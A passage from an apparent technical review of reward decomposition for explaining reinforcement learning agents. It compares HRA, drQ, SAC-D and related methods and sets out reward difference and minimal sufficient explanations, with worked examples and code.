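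HRA adds up separate maxima where it should take the maximum of a sum. The sum of maxima is never smaller, and it is larger whenever the types disagree about the best next action. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can stop an agent from reaching any goal. Suppose that an agent can either stay where it is or move to one of two goals, each worth 1, and that reaching a goal ends the episode. HRA values moving to either goal at 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values staying at 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each component is calculated as if the agent will move to that component's goal next. The same calculation applies on every later move, so the agent never leaves.

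Pac-Boy is a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. In experiments with a discount factor of 0.9, the HRA-style agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruits no longer had enough influence to keep it there.

HRA remains attractive because it can learn quickly. Each component can ignore most of the state. In a fruit-collecting task, for example, a component rewarded for only one fruit can ignore where the others are. Van Seijen and colleagues introduced HRA for its learning speed and accepted that its values would generally not lead to the best policy. In the fruit task, on a 10 × 10 grid, HRA clearly outperformed a deep Q-network of the same size, and a version with extra knowledge about the game exceeded human scores in Ms. Pac-Man. HRA wasn't designed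 for explanation, and a good score isn't evidence that its component values are accurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that these values fail to describe the agent's actual policy even when it performs well.

Checking that the components add up won't reveal the problem, because an HRA agent chooses actions by their sum, so the totals always match. van Seijen and colleagues also tried a version in which every component assumes that the agent will move at random from now on. These components add up to the true Q-value of a single policy, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. Laroche and colleagues observe that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge, since a random walker would probably fall off. A better check is to run the agent many times and compare each component's value with the discounted reward of that type that the agent then collects.

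### What exploration does to decomposed SARSA

Decomposed SARSA passes this check as long as the agent keeps exploring. Erwig and colleagues took the method from Russell and Zimdars and used it to train the fruit-collecting program. Developers normally switch exploration off after training, which causes difficulty.

For example, an agent might learn to walk along the edge of a cliff, where a fall gives a reward of −10. If it has four moves and picks one at random 20% of the time during training, it steps off the edge 5% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risk on the next step alone contributes −0.45 to the cliff component of a move along the edge. After training, the agent takes no random steps and never falls, so someone who sees a substantial cliff penalty for this safe path might conclude that the agent has misjudged the danger.

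Less exploration would reduce the error but make the values of alternative actions less accurate. An explanation needs those values to compare the chosen action with the alternatives, and Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that an agent can only learn them accurately by trying those actions.

### What the theory guarantees for drQ

drQ avoids this trade-off because the agent can explore freely while learning about the policy without exploration. Each update has three steps. The agent adds up the component values of every action available in the next state, finds the action a⁺ with the highest total, and then moves every component toward r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺).

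Adding the updates for all types shows what happens to the Q-value:

Σ_c Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Σ_c Q_c(s, a) + α(r + γ Σ_c Q_c(s′, a⁺))

Since a⁺ is the action with the highest total, the last sum is the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all next actions. The right-hand side is therefore the ordinary Q-learning update, as Laroche and colleagues showed in an early version of their paper. If the estimates are in a table, a drQ agent and a Q-learning agent with the same starting Q-values and the same experience will make the same choices, so the labels add information without reducing performance.

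The total therefore converges to the right value, but an explanation also needs the parts to be right. Juozapaitis and colleagues, who adapted drQ from an earlier method for teams of agents, were the first to prove that every component value converges, with probability 1, to its correct value under the optimal policy. Their proof requires the usual conditions for Q-learning. The agent must update every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so that the corrections shrink, but not too fast.

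Early in training, the action with the highest total value keeps changing, so each component is learning about a changing policy. The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on every update shrinking the expected error by a fixed proportion, which does not hold for the components at this stage. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that it does hold after a finite number of updates, and that the components then converge to their correct values.

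Once the policy has settled, a drQ component shows how much reward of its type that policy will earn, which is what an explanation needs. Fatemi and Tavakoli appear to disagree. They study a broader family of methods with the same rule for the next action, and they remark that the value of a single channel has no meaning of its own, such as the expected reward from that channel. Their theorem covers only the total. They are right in the sense that a drQ component does not show the most reward of its type that any policy could earn. Their warning is also a good reason not to read much into component values before the policy has settled.

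Ties between later actions can also make the components ambiguous. Suppose the gold after action Y were also worth 9. Taking the gold and taking the treasure would then be equally good, so the components of Y could correctly be either 8.1 for gold and 0 for treasure, or 0 for gold and 8.1 for treasure. In a large problem with estimated values, a tiny change in the estimates could switch the components from one pair to the other while barely changing the Q-value. If component values jump between training runs, the cause may therefore be a near-tie later in the episode, which is worth checking before looking for a bug.

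Laroche and colleagues prove that the drQ rule, which they call "empathic", leads to the optimal policy if every component receives the full state. The guarantee no longer holds if each component receives only the part of the state that affects its own reward, as in fast versions of HRA. For example, a gold component that receives only information about the gold cannot predict whether the agent will turn aside for treasure. The rule still worked well in Pac-Boy with such restricted inputs, and it handled noisy rewards better than HRA did.

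### Using drQ with neural networks

Juozapaitis and colleagues' version of drQ for neural networks, drDQN, extends the deep Q-network. The agent stores its experiences in a memory and trains on random batches from it. It also keeps an older copy of the network to calculate the targets, so that they don't shift with every correction. For each type *c*, with current weights θ_c and older weights θ′_c, training reduces the loss

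L(θ_c) = Σ_i (y_c,i − Q_c(s_i, a_i; θ_c))²

where *i* runs over the experiences in the batch. The target y_c,i is the reward r_c,i alone if the episode ended there, and otherwise

y_c,i = r_c,i + γ Q_c(s′_i, a⁺_i; θ′_c)

The action a⁺_i is the one with the highest sum of component values in the next state, according to the older copy. The networks for different reward types can share their first layers.

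In code, the difference between drQ and HRA is the position of one line:

```
total = sum(old_Q[c](next_state) for c in types)   # one total per action
best = argmax(total)                               # chosen once, for all types
for c in types:
    target[c] = reward[c] + gamma * old_Q[c](next_state)[best]
```

If the loop calculated `best` from `old_Q[c]` alone, the program would run without an error but train an HRA agent. Someone converting existing code could easily make this mistake by repeating the old update for each reward type.

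The convergence theorem covers tables, not networks, so whether drDQN produces accurate component values is a matter for experiment.

### The Cliffworld experiment

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this in Cliffworld, a grid small enough that they could calculate the exact component values. Its cells may contain cliffs (−10), gold bars (10), a monster, an upper treasure (1) or a lower treasure (15). Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best policy is to go around and along the cliffs to the lower treasure while avoiding the monster.

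They trained drDQN and deep versions of decomposed SARSA and HRA, and averaged the results over five runs. At regular points in training, they used the rules of the game to calculate the exact component values of the policy each agent would follow without exploration, then measured the average difference between these values and the agent's estimates. For drDQN and decomposed SARSA, the error fell almost to zero, and both learned the best policy. HRA's error remained large, and it failed to learn the task.

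In one cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right, into the wall, until the episode ran out, although moving up would have taken the treasure. The component values show why. All three methods gave similar predictions for treasure, but HRA also predicted gold for every move except up, which ends the episode. Its gold component was calculated as if the agent would collect the gold among the cliffs after bumping into the wall, and its treasure component as if the agent would take the treasure. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step reduces the value of a treasure worth 15 by only 0.15, so predicting a small amount of gold that the agent will never collect is enough to keep it at the wall.

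HRA's component values are faithful here in one respect, since the extra gold did determine the choice, but they are false as a forecast. Knowing what determined the choice can be enough for a programmer looking for the bug, and Juozapaitis and colleagues found this one by reading the components. The values would badly mislead an end user who took the bars as a prediction of what the agent is about to do.

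The experiment is strong evidence against using HRA for explanation, but much weaker evidence for preferring drQ to decomposed SARSA, because those two had almost the same accuracy. The preference for drQ therefore rests mainly on the argument about exploration. Cliffworld is also an easy test for a network, because the input was only the agent's cell and each component had a single linear layer, which amounts to a table.

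### Continuous actions and SAC-D

drQ has to compare the totals of all available actions, which is impossible when the action is a steering angle or a set of motor forces. Actor-critic methods handle such problems with two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor learns to output actions that the critic rates highly. MacGlashan and colleagues give a recipe for adding reward types to these methods. The programmer gives the critic one output per type, trains each output on its own reward with the method's usual update, and adds up the outputs before using them to improve the actor. All components use the same next action, which the actor chooses, so they avoid HRA's mistake.

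They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. The bonus becomes an extra reward type. This direct conversion performed significantly worse than ordinary SAC, so they needed two corrections.

Critics tend to overestimate because the actor learns to choose the actions they overrate, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. When rewards are split into types, taking the lower estimate for each type can make the total too low. Suppose one critic predicts −4 for crashes and 10 for progress, a total of 6, and the other predicts −2 and 7, a total of 5. Taking the lower estimate for each type gives −4 and 7, a total of 3, which is lower than either critic's total. SAC-D corrects this by taking both values from the critic with the lower total, which gives −2 and 7, a total of 5.

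The other correction deals with conflicts inside the critic. The reward types share most of the network, so a change that improves the prediction for one type may worsen it for another. SAC-D-CAGrad uses conflict-averse gradient descent, a technique developed for training one network on several tasks. At every step, it reweights the updates for the different types so that the type that benefits least improves as much as possible. In practice, this stops a type with very large errors from dominating the training.

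MacGlashan and colleagues compared these versions with SAC on eight simulated control tasks, including several with walking robots, and ran each task ten times. They used settings other researchers had published for SAC, without tuning them for the new methods. Overall, SAC-D-CAGrad slightly outperformed SAC, although its scores varied more. It did significantly better on a task in which a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, but MacGlashan and colleagues make no strong claim about when to expect such gains. SAC-D without conflict-averse gradients performed similarly to SAC or slightly worse on most tasks.

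The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where SAC-D did much worse than the other methods. Even an untrained Ant rarely fails badly enough to end the episode, so the critic was trained on few endings. When an episode ends, the reward for moving forward, the bonus for staying healthy and the penalty for using the motors all stop at once. These changes partly cancel out in a single Q-value, which may be why SAC was less affected. SAC-D has to predict a large jump in each component, and the resulting errors destabilized training. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed the endings from the task, the gap between SAC-D and SAC became much smaller.

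Conflict-averse gradients solved the problem on Ant but are slow to compute. On the obstacle task, SAC made 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142 and SAC-D-CAGrad 26, so a million steps take about 1.6, 2 and 10.7 hours. A sensible approach is to start with SAC-D, watch the error of each component, and add conflict-averse gradients only if one of the errors grows too large. MacGlashan and colleagues also suggest that a faster solver or a more careful definition of when episodes end might make the slow version unnecessary.

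These comparisons measured the agents' performance, not the accuracy of their component values. SAC-D's values also describe the somewhat random policy used in training, but the tests ran the agent with the randomness switched off. The values can therefore have a mild form of the problem with decomposed SARSA.

### Separate reward types in PPO

PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, can also use a critic with several outputs. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, built one for robots and resolved conflicts with less computation. They divide the reward terms into those for the task, such as moving forward, and those that keep the movement smooth or efficient. When the two kinds conflict, the method removes the part of the efficiency terms' change to the policy that opposes the task. For example, if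 the task reward would change the policy's weights by (1, 0) and the energy penalty would change them by (−1, 1), the method reduces the penalty's change to (0, 1). Across 13 standard robot tasks, their agents did 4.6% better on average than ordinary PPO, with little extra computation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also found that separate outputs help when using PPO to train image generators on three rewards at once.

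Such methods can weaken the link between the component values and the agent's behaviour. Giving the task priority affects the policy but isn't part of the reward, so the components no longer contain everything that shaped the agent's choices. Rescaling has a similar effect. PPO programs usually standardize their estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected. Munn and colleagues warn that doing this separately for each reward type erases the types' relative importance, so they use a single scale for all types.

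A more basic limitation is that PPO's critic estimates the value of each state, not of each action. It could predict a large crash penalty from a car's present position, but not whether braking would reduce it. To explain why the car braked instead of keeping its speed, the programmer needs component values for both actions, which drDQN and SAC-D provide.

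## Comparing two actions by what each is expected to earn

An agent trained with drDQN can give a component value for every action and reward type. The fruit-collecting program has nine reward types and four actions, so every move comes with 36 values. In Erwig and colleagues' example, a chart of these values makes it fairly easy to see why the agent prefers moving right to moving down, since right has higher values for almost every fruit and a lower risk of lightning. It is harder to see why right is better than up, because each action has higher values for some of the fruits.

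### The reward difference explanation

Erwig and colleagues therefore subtract one action's component values from the other's. The result is a *reward difference explanation* (RDX). For actions a₁ and a₂ in state *s*, it contains one difference for each reward type *c*:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to choose a₁, and a negative one is a reason to choose a₂. Because the component values add up to the Q-value, their differences add up to the gap between the two actions' Q-values.

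Suppose that a car comes up behind a slow truck on a highway and overtakes it instead of following. Its reward has five types, with these invented component values:

| Reward type | Overtake | Follow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Speed | 22 | 19 | +3 |
| Comfort | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Fuel | −11 | −6 | −5 |
| Lane | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Q-value | 7 | 5 | +2 |

The agent prefers overtaking because it expects this to earn 2 more in total than staying behind the truck. It expects overtaking to be faster, a little smoother, and safer than driving close behind a truck that may brake, but it also expects to use more fuel and receive a small penalty for leaving its lane.

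The sizes of the differences also show how easily the preference could change. If the agent has overestimated the collision advantage by more than 2, following is the better choice. Following would also be preferred if the weight on fuel rose by more than 40%, because the fuel difference would grow from −5 to beyond −7 and outweigh the other four, which add up to 7. This estimate assumes the policy is not retrained.

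Juozapaitis and colleagues built a viewer for such comparisons. A programmer loads a saved run, steps through it and picks two actions in any state. The viewer then draws the RDX as a bar chart with one bar for each reward type.

### Why people ask about an alternative

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews research in philosophy and psychology and argues that comparing an action with a particular alternative suits the way people ask for explanations. Someone who asks why a thing happened has usually expected something else. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and what the person expected the *foil*. For example, someone may ask why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

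Miller draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that such questions are easier to answer than a plain "why", because the answer has to cover only what differs between the two cases. The foil also shows which part of the decision the person does not understand. A passenger who asks why the car didn't stay behind the truck needs to hear about the truck and the fuel, not about how the car keeps to its lane.

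An RDX is contrastive in that it compares two actions in the same state. It assumes that the agent follows the same policy after either action, so all the differences come from that one choice. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes questions about an event and an alternative that didn't happen from questions about two events that both happened, in different situations. If the car overtook a truck today but followed one yesterday, subtracting yesterday's component values from today's would mix the effect of the action with the effect of the traffic. Counterfactual states, which vary the state, are better suited to explaining that difference.

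People often leave the foil unstated, and Miller warns that it can be hard to determine. A programmer can pick the foil in the viewer. A tool for end users needs a default, and the second-best action is a reasonable one, though it may not be the action the user had in mind.

Contrastive explanations may not help people, even though people often ask contrastive questions. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked around 50 people to predict an agent's moves in a maze from a small decision tree. Complete trees gave the agent's action in every case, while contrastive trees gave it only where the agent departed from a simple rule that participants had memorized. The complete trees generally worked better when they were the same size as the contrastive trees or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. This result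 applies only indirectly to the RDX, which contains both sides of the comparison. The trees described a whole policy, and participants had to recall the rule. The result is still a reason to test contrastive explanations on users before relying on them.

### The fewest reasons that decide a comparison

Five differences are easy to read, but Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that an RDX with many reward types can overwhelm people. They shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which has a positive half and a negative half.

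The positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The program first adds up the sizes of the negative differences to get the disadvantage *d*. For overtaking, *d* = 5 + 1 = 6. It then adds positive differences, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds *d*. Collision alone gives 4, and collision and speed together give 7, so MSX⁺ consists of collision and speed and excludes comfort.

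The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why all of those advantages are necessary to support the agent's preference. The program removes the smallest advantage from MSX⁺ and adds up the rest. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this sum the just-insufficient advantage, *v*, which here is 7 − 3 = 4. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds *v*. Fuel, at 5, is enough by itself, so the lane penalty is left out.

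| Quantity | Value | What a programmer can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage, *d* | 6 | The advantages of overtaking must be worth more than 6 |
| MSX⁺ | Collision and speed, 7 | These two are enough, even without comfort |
| Just-insufficient advantage, *v* | 4 | Without speed, only the collision advantage of 4 remains |
| MSX⁻ | Fuel, 5 | The extra fuel outweighs the collision advantage on its own |

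The car overtakes because the expected reduction in collision risk and increase in speed together outweigh the extra fuel use. A programmer who thinks safety alone should outweigh fuel has a reason to check the crash penalty and the weight on fuel.

The calculation takes a few lines of code:

```
def fewest(sizes, target):        # largest first, until the sum exceeds target
    chosen = []
    for x in sorted(sizes, reverse=True):
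        if sum(chosen) > target: break
        chosen.append(x)
    return chosen

in_favour, against = [4, 3, 1], [5, 1]
d = sum(against)                  # 6
plus = fewest(in_favour, d)       # [4, 3]
v = sum(plus) - min(plus)         # 4
minus = fewest(against, v)        # [5]
```

If the chosen action is better on every reward type, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both halves of the MSX empty. The code above would still pick one advantage, so a programmer has to handle this case separately. At the other extreme, explaining the choice may require every reason, which makes the MSX as long as the RDX.

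An MSX can also omit a reason that mattered as much as one it includes. Suppose comfort were worth +3, the same as speed. Collision plus either speed or comfort would then total 7. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties alphabetically, so the MSX would list collision and comfort. A programmer might conclude that the car overtakes partly for comfort and remove the comfort reward. With the existing values, the car would still overtake, because speed could replace comfort.

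The result also depends on how the programmer split the reward. If speed and fuel formed a single type called efficiency, its difference would be −2. The disadvantage would then be 3, and collision alone would outweigh it. The explanation would be shorter, but the programmer would no longer see that the agent is trading fuel for speed.

### Results from the fruit-collecting program

Erwig and colleagues defined only the positive half of the MSX and tried it on their fruit-collecting agent. When they compared moving right with moving up, four of the nine reward types favoured up, by 0.20 in total. The three largest advantages of moving right totalled 0.22, so three fruits were enough to explain the choice. When they compared right with left, one fruit was enough, because its advantage of 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12.

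They then counted the reward types in the MSX for every pair of actions under an optimal policy. There could have been up to eight, but in the vast majority of cases there was only one. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small game in which most reward types are for fruits at fixed locations, so a single move will often bring the agent closer to one fruit. A robot whose reward has a dozen overlapping terms for speed, balance and effort may need longer explanations.

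The margins in both examples are only about 0.02. If the agent had overestimated the value of that one fruit by slightly more than this, the MSX for right against left would have needed a second reward type. A programmer should compare the margin with the typical error of the component values before treating the MSX as the reason for a choice.

### A stricter standard from planning

Before minimal sufficient explanations were used in reinforcement learning, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) developed them in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* for planning systems, which calculate the best policy from a complete model of the task instead of learning it. One of their systems recommended courses to computer science students. A typical explanation was that taking a certain pair of courses would probably lead to completing six courses by the final term, which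 would happen about 0.86 times on average, as often as with any other choice.

Each statement of this kind stands for one term in the value of the recommended action. A term is the expected number of times an outcome occurs, multiplied by its reward. The program adds terms to the explanation until they prove that the action is the best available. Two requirements make this standard stricter than the MSX's.

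An explanation has to show why the chosen action is better than every alternative. Erwig and colleagues point out that an action may be better than different alternatives for unrelated reasons, and a single explanation must then include them all. Overtaking might be better than following because it is faster, and better than pulling over because it carries less risk of being hit from behind, so the explanation would need both reasons.

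The program also counts each omitted term at its lowest possible reward. If Khan and colleagues' rule were applied to the overtaking example, these substitutions would have to lower overtaking's total by less than 2, because overtaking beats following by only 2. If the worst case for each reward type were at least 2 below the agent's estimate, the explanation would have to include all five types. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the disadvantages the agent predicted, because its preference is based on them.

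In practice, Khan and colleagues' explanations were fairly short. For course advice, 134 of the 182 explanations needed only one of the four terms, and 48 needed two. Their second system prompted people with dementia as they washed their hands and gave its explanations to a caregiver. Across 382 starting states, those explanations needed two to six of 19 terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In course advising, the second-best action averaged 46% of the best action's value when one term was enough and 81% when the explanation needed two.

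The stricter standard gives a proof that the action is optimal, as long as the model is right. An MSX shows only that the agent values one action above another. When there are few actions, a programmer can compare the chosen action with each alternative. In the fruit game, three MSXs, for right against up, down and left, show that right has the highest Q-value of the four moves, but not that the Q-values are correct.

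Khan and colleagues also asked 37 students to rate their explanations. In 71% of cases, the students said the explanation gave them extra information that helped with the decision. They initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those. Many also wanted to ask, "Why is action a better than action b?", especially when they preferred a different course, so Khan and colleagues extended the system to show the same terms for both choices, which is close to what an RDX does.

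The MSX can be useful even when the Q-value is not a sum of the agent's predictions. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) describes agents that predict meaningful features of the future and combine them non-linearly to obtain a Q-value. Comparing the features' contributions then takes more than subtraction, but once the contributions are known, the MSX can shorten the list in the same way.

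### What a reward difference leaves out

A difference of +4 for collisions shows that the agent expects fewer or less serious collisions if it overtakes. It does not show whether the agent is reacting to the truck's brake lights or to a shadow on the road, though a saliency map can help with that. It also doesn't show whether following the truck really is dangerous. To check this, the programmer can run a simulator many times from the same state, forcing each action in turn, and compare the average discounted crash penalties that follow.

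Subtraction also removes whatever the two actions have in common. If overtaking and following both had a collision value of −50, the difference would be 0 and the chart would show no bar for collisions. Leaving out the bar is correct, because a shared danger does not explain why the car preferred one action to the other, just as being hot does not explain why Elizabeth chose the door over the air conditioning. But someone who has to approve the car needs to know that both actions are dangerous, so the component values should stay visible next to the RDX.

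The MSX can also hide a danger by keeping only the largest differences. In the fruit game, much of the loss from lightning appears under fruit, so the MSX may list one fruit and omit lightning even if the agent chose its move to avoid a dangerous cell.

An RDX is also limited because it changes only one action. It compares overtaking now with following for one step and then acting according to the policy, which may well mean overtaking on the next step. The differences are therefore often small. In the fruit game, one fruit is worth 2, but the advantage that decided between right and left was only 0.14, probably because an agent that starts in the wrong direction can turn back.

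A person who asks why the car didn't follow the truck is probably asking about the next few minutes, not a single action. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) let the foil, the alternative the user asks about, be a whole course of action. In their example, the user asks why the agent moves up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program raises the Q-values of the actions in the question, so that a copy of the agent follows the user's suggestion for a while. It then simulates both policies and reports the consequences that only one of them produces, such as meeting a monster. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations about policies to those about single actions. The survey measured preference, so it doesn't show that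 people understood the agent better.

### Splitting the Q-value by time step

An RDX also does not show when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, but with a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for flying up and 3.52 for flying down. Splitting these values by reward type would show that one comes from treasure and the other from coins, but not that the first coin comes several steps before the treasure.

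Their method, *temporal reward decomposition*, replaces the single Q-value with a list. The first N entries are the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each of the next N steps, and one last entry covers everything later. With N = 4, the drone's lists are:

| Action | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | After that | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
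| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −2.45 | 0.26 |

The entries add up to the Q-value for the same reason component values do. The drone flies down because the coins come sooner, so discounting reduces their value less.

The agent learns the list by shifting its predictions for the next state. After the first move down, coins lie on each of the next four steps, so the list in the new state is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0. The program multiplies each entry by the discount factor, which gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0. It then adds the last two entries together, moves every entry one place later and puts the reward just received, 0, in first place. The result is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, which is the target for moving down in the original state. As in drQ, all entries use the same next action, the one with the highest total.

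The program has to correct each entry separately. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the entries, the agent did not learn the right lists, probably because many different lists have the same sum.

A long list needs many network outputs, so the programmer can group steps together. Grouping them in pairs changes the list for flying down to 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81. Six groups of five steps cover the same period as 30 single steps, but don't show exactly when within each group a reward is expected.

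Towers and colleagues used existing deep Q-networks for three Atari games as teachers to train new agents with the longer output. The new agents came close to their teachers' scores or exceeded them, with one scoring 399 in Breakout against its teacher's 387. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary deep Q-network. The method is therefore practical for someone who already has an agent with a single reward, although, as with any retraining, the explanations describe the new agent rather than the original.

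A Space Invaders agent whose lists covered 40 steps predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits a game in which the player can shoot only periodically. The first two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while later ones were spread over several steps because their predicted timing was less certain. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward sooner and doing nothing brought a similar one slightly later. After that the lists were almost the same, probably because the agent would fire a moment later anyway. An ordinary RDX would show only a small advantage for firing, so a programmer could not tell whether doing nothing delayed the reward or slightly reduced it.

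Towers and colleagues left combining time steps with reward types to future work. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, combined them for a simulated taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. For an already trained policy, a separate program learns the probability of events such as a pickup or an empty tank at each future step. It estimates how often an event will occur within one step, two steps and so on. Subtracting the estimate for six steps from the estimate for seven gives the probability at the seventh. Multiplying each probability by the event's reward gives the expected reward of each type at each step.

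In one state, the taxi's policy moves south although it could move east. If the taxi goes south, it will most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but there is about a 50% chance that traffic will leave it without fuel at step 6. If it goes east, it refuels first and takes a longer trip, with a similar overall risk. Because the penalty for an empty tank is 100, this risk matters far more to a passenger than the difference between the routes. It would almost disappear from an ordinary RDX, but the timeline shows it for both actions.

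With five reward types and 40 steps, each action has 200 numbers to read, so a display will usually need to group the steps or show only a few types at a time. Some predictions can also be unreliable. Ruggeri and colleagues compared theirs with exact calculations and found very small errors on average, but some large ones. For the probability that the taxi moves at a given step, the largest error was about 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. An unexpected peak in the timeline of a rejected action is therefore worth checking in a simulator before anyone changes the reward because of it.

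## Explaining agents whose reward was not split in advance

Ruggeri and colleagues' timelines come from a separate program that analyzes a policy after training. A programmer can similarly get component values for a trained agent without retraining it, as long as the reward is a sum of named parts. If it isn't, the programmer has to find a split first. A language model trained on human preferences may have no reward code to split.

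### Estimating component values for a finished agent

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) presents such a method for agents that control computer networks. In one example, a server sends a video in chunks of a few seconds, and the agent picks the picture quality of each chunk. The reward adds points for quality and subtracts penalties for changes in quality and for stalling, when the video stops to wait for data. The agent chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although the two moments had very similar histories. LIME, a widely used tool that lists the most influential inputs, gave nearly the same list for both choices at both moments. CrystalBox's component values were more helpful because they predicted stalling only at the moment when the agent chose medium quality.

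To produce these values, the programmer runs the finished agent in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions, and logs the reward of each type at every step. Because an RDX also needs the values of alternative actions, some runs start with an action the agent would not have chosen, after which the agent continues as usual. The programmer then adds up the discounted rewards of each type over the next five steps and trains a new neural network to predict these totals from the action and the agent's internal representation of the state.

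Suppose that each chunk earns 4 in high quality and 3 in medium, that a stall costs 10 and that the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent keeps to one quality for five chunks, high quality earns 16.4 and medium 12.3. A stall on the second chunk costs 9 after discounting. Each run either contains the stall or doesn't, and the network learns to predict the average:

| Chance of a stall in high quality | Action | Quality | Stalling | Total |
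|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | High | 16.4 | −4.5 | 11.9 |
| 1 in 2 | Medium | 12.3 | 0 | 12.3 |
| 1 in 10 | High | 16.4 | −0.9 | 15.5 |
| 1 in 10 | Medium | 12.3 | 0 | 12.3 |

The method treats the agent as fixed and needs nothing from its training algorithm, so it also works for continuous actions and for PPO, whose own critic can't compare actions.

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on a video agent built for Puffer, a public streaming platform, and on Aurora, an agent that sets how fast a computer sends data. They compared CrystalBox's predictions with the actual rewards in recordings kept out of training. They also tested two simpler methods, which simulate possible futures from training recordings either picked at random or matched to current conditions. CrystalBox had the smallest errors for every reward type in both tasks, for both chosen and rejected actions. It produced its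 predictions in under 10 milliseconds, while the simpler methods took 50 to 250. It also predicted most of the long stalls that followed the video agent's own choices, while the simpler methods predicted none of them. It did worst on rejected actions in Aurora's task, where it raised many false alarms about lost data.

These tests measure how well CrystalBox predicts future rewards, not whether it identifies what determined the agent's choice. Suppose a car brakes for a shadow because it overestimates the danger. If the programmer trained it with drDQN, its component values would include the mistaken crash estimate. CrystalBox learns from what happens in the simulator, so it would predict that braking reduces progress without affecting crashes. The programmer would learn that braking is a mistake, but not why the car makes it. When CrystalBox predicts a higher total for an action the agent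 rejected, either the agent or the predictor is wrong, and further simulation can show which.

The five-step limit is another restriction. It suits video, where a lower quality setting affects the viewer one step later. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, five steps cover only half a second, so a crash two seconds away would not appear in any component value. The programmer can extend the limit, but longer totals vary more between runs and need more data. The method also relies on informative rewards at every step, and Patel and colleagues expect it to have more trouble in games such as chess, where rewards are rare.

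With Aurora, Patel and colleagues tried training the predictor together with the agent but found no good balance between the two. Giving the agent's training more weight made the predictions worse, while giving the predictor more weight made the agent worse without improving the predictions.

### Using a language model to split the reward code

CrystalBox needs a separate reward for each type, but many reward functions return only the total. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, have a language model rewrite the function. Their test case is an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. Its reward is:

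r = −(100e₁² + 100e₂² + u²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two water levels, and u is the size of the change in the pump voltages. The language model receives the reward code and a description of the tanks. It returns a function that gives each penalty separately, along with a list of names. TalkToAgent then simulates what happens after the moment the user asks about and plots each penalty over time. In one case, the plot showed that the agent concentrated on the second tank's level before reducing both errors together.

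TalkToAgent divides the work among five language model roles. A coordinator chooses the type of explanation, a coder writes any new code, an evaluator checks it, and an explainer describes the result. If the code crashes or the evaluator rejects it, a debugger suggests corrections and the coder tries again. In the tests, the system stopped after ten failed attempts.

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions. With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples, it chose the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the smallest model they tried. They also had the system write ten alternative control policies and found that the debugger greatly reduced failures. However, they give no error rate for splitting rewards. They say the evaluator checks reward code too, but its published instructions mention only policies, so a faulty split that runs without crashing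 might go unnoticed.

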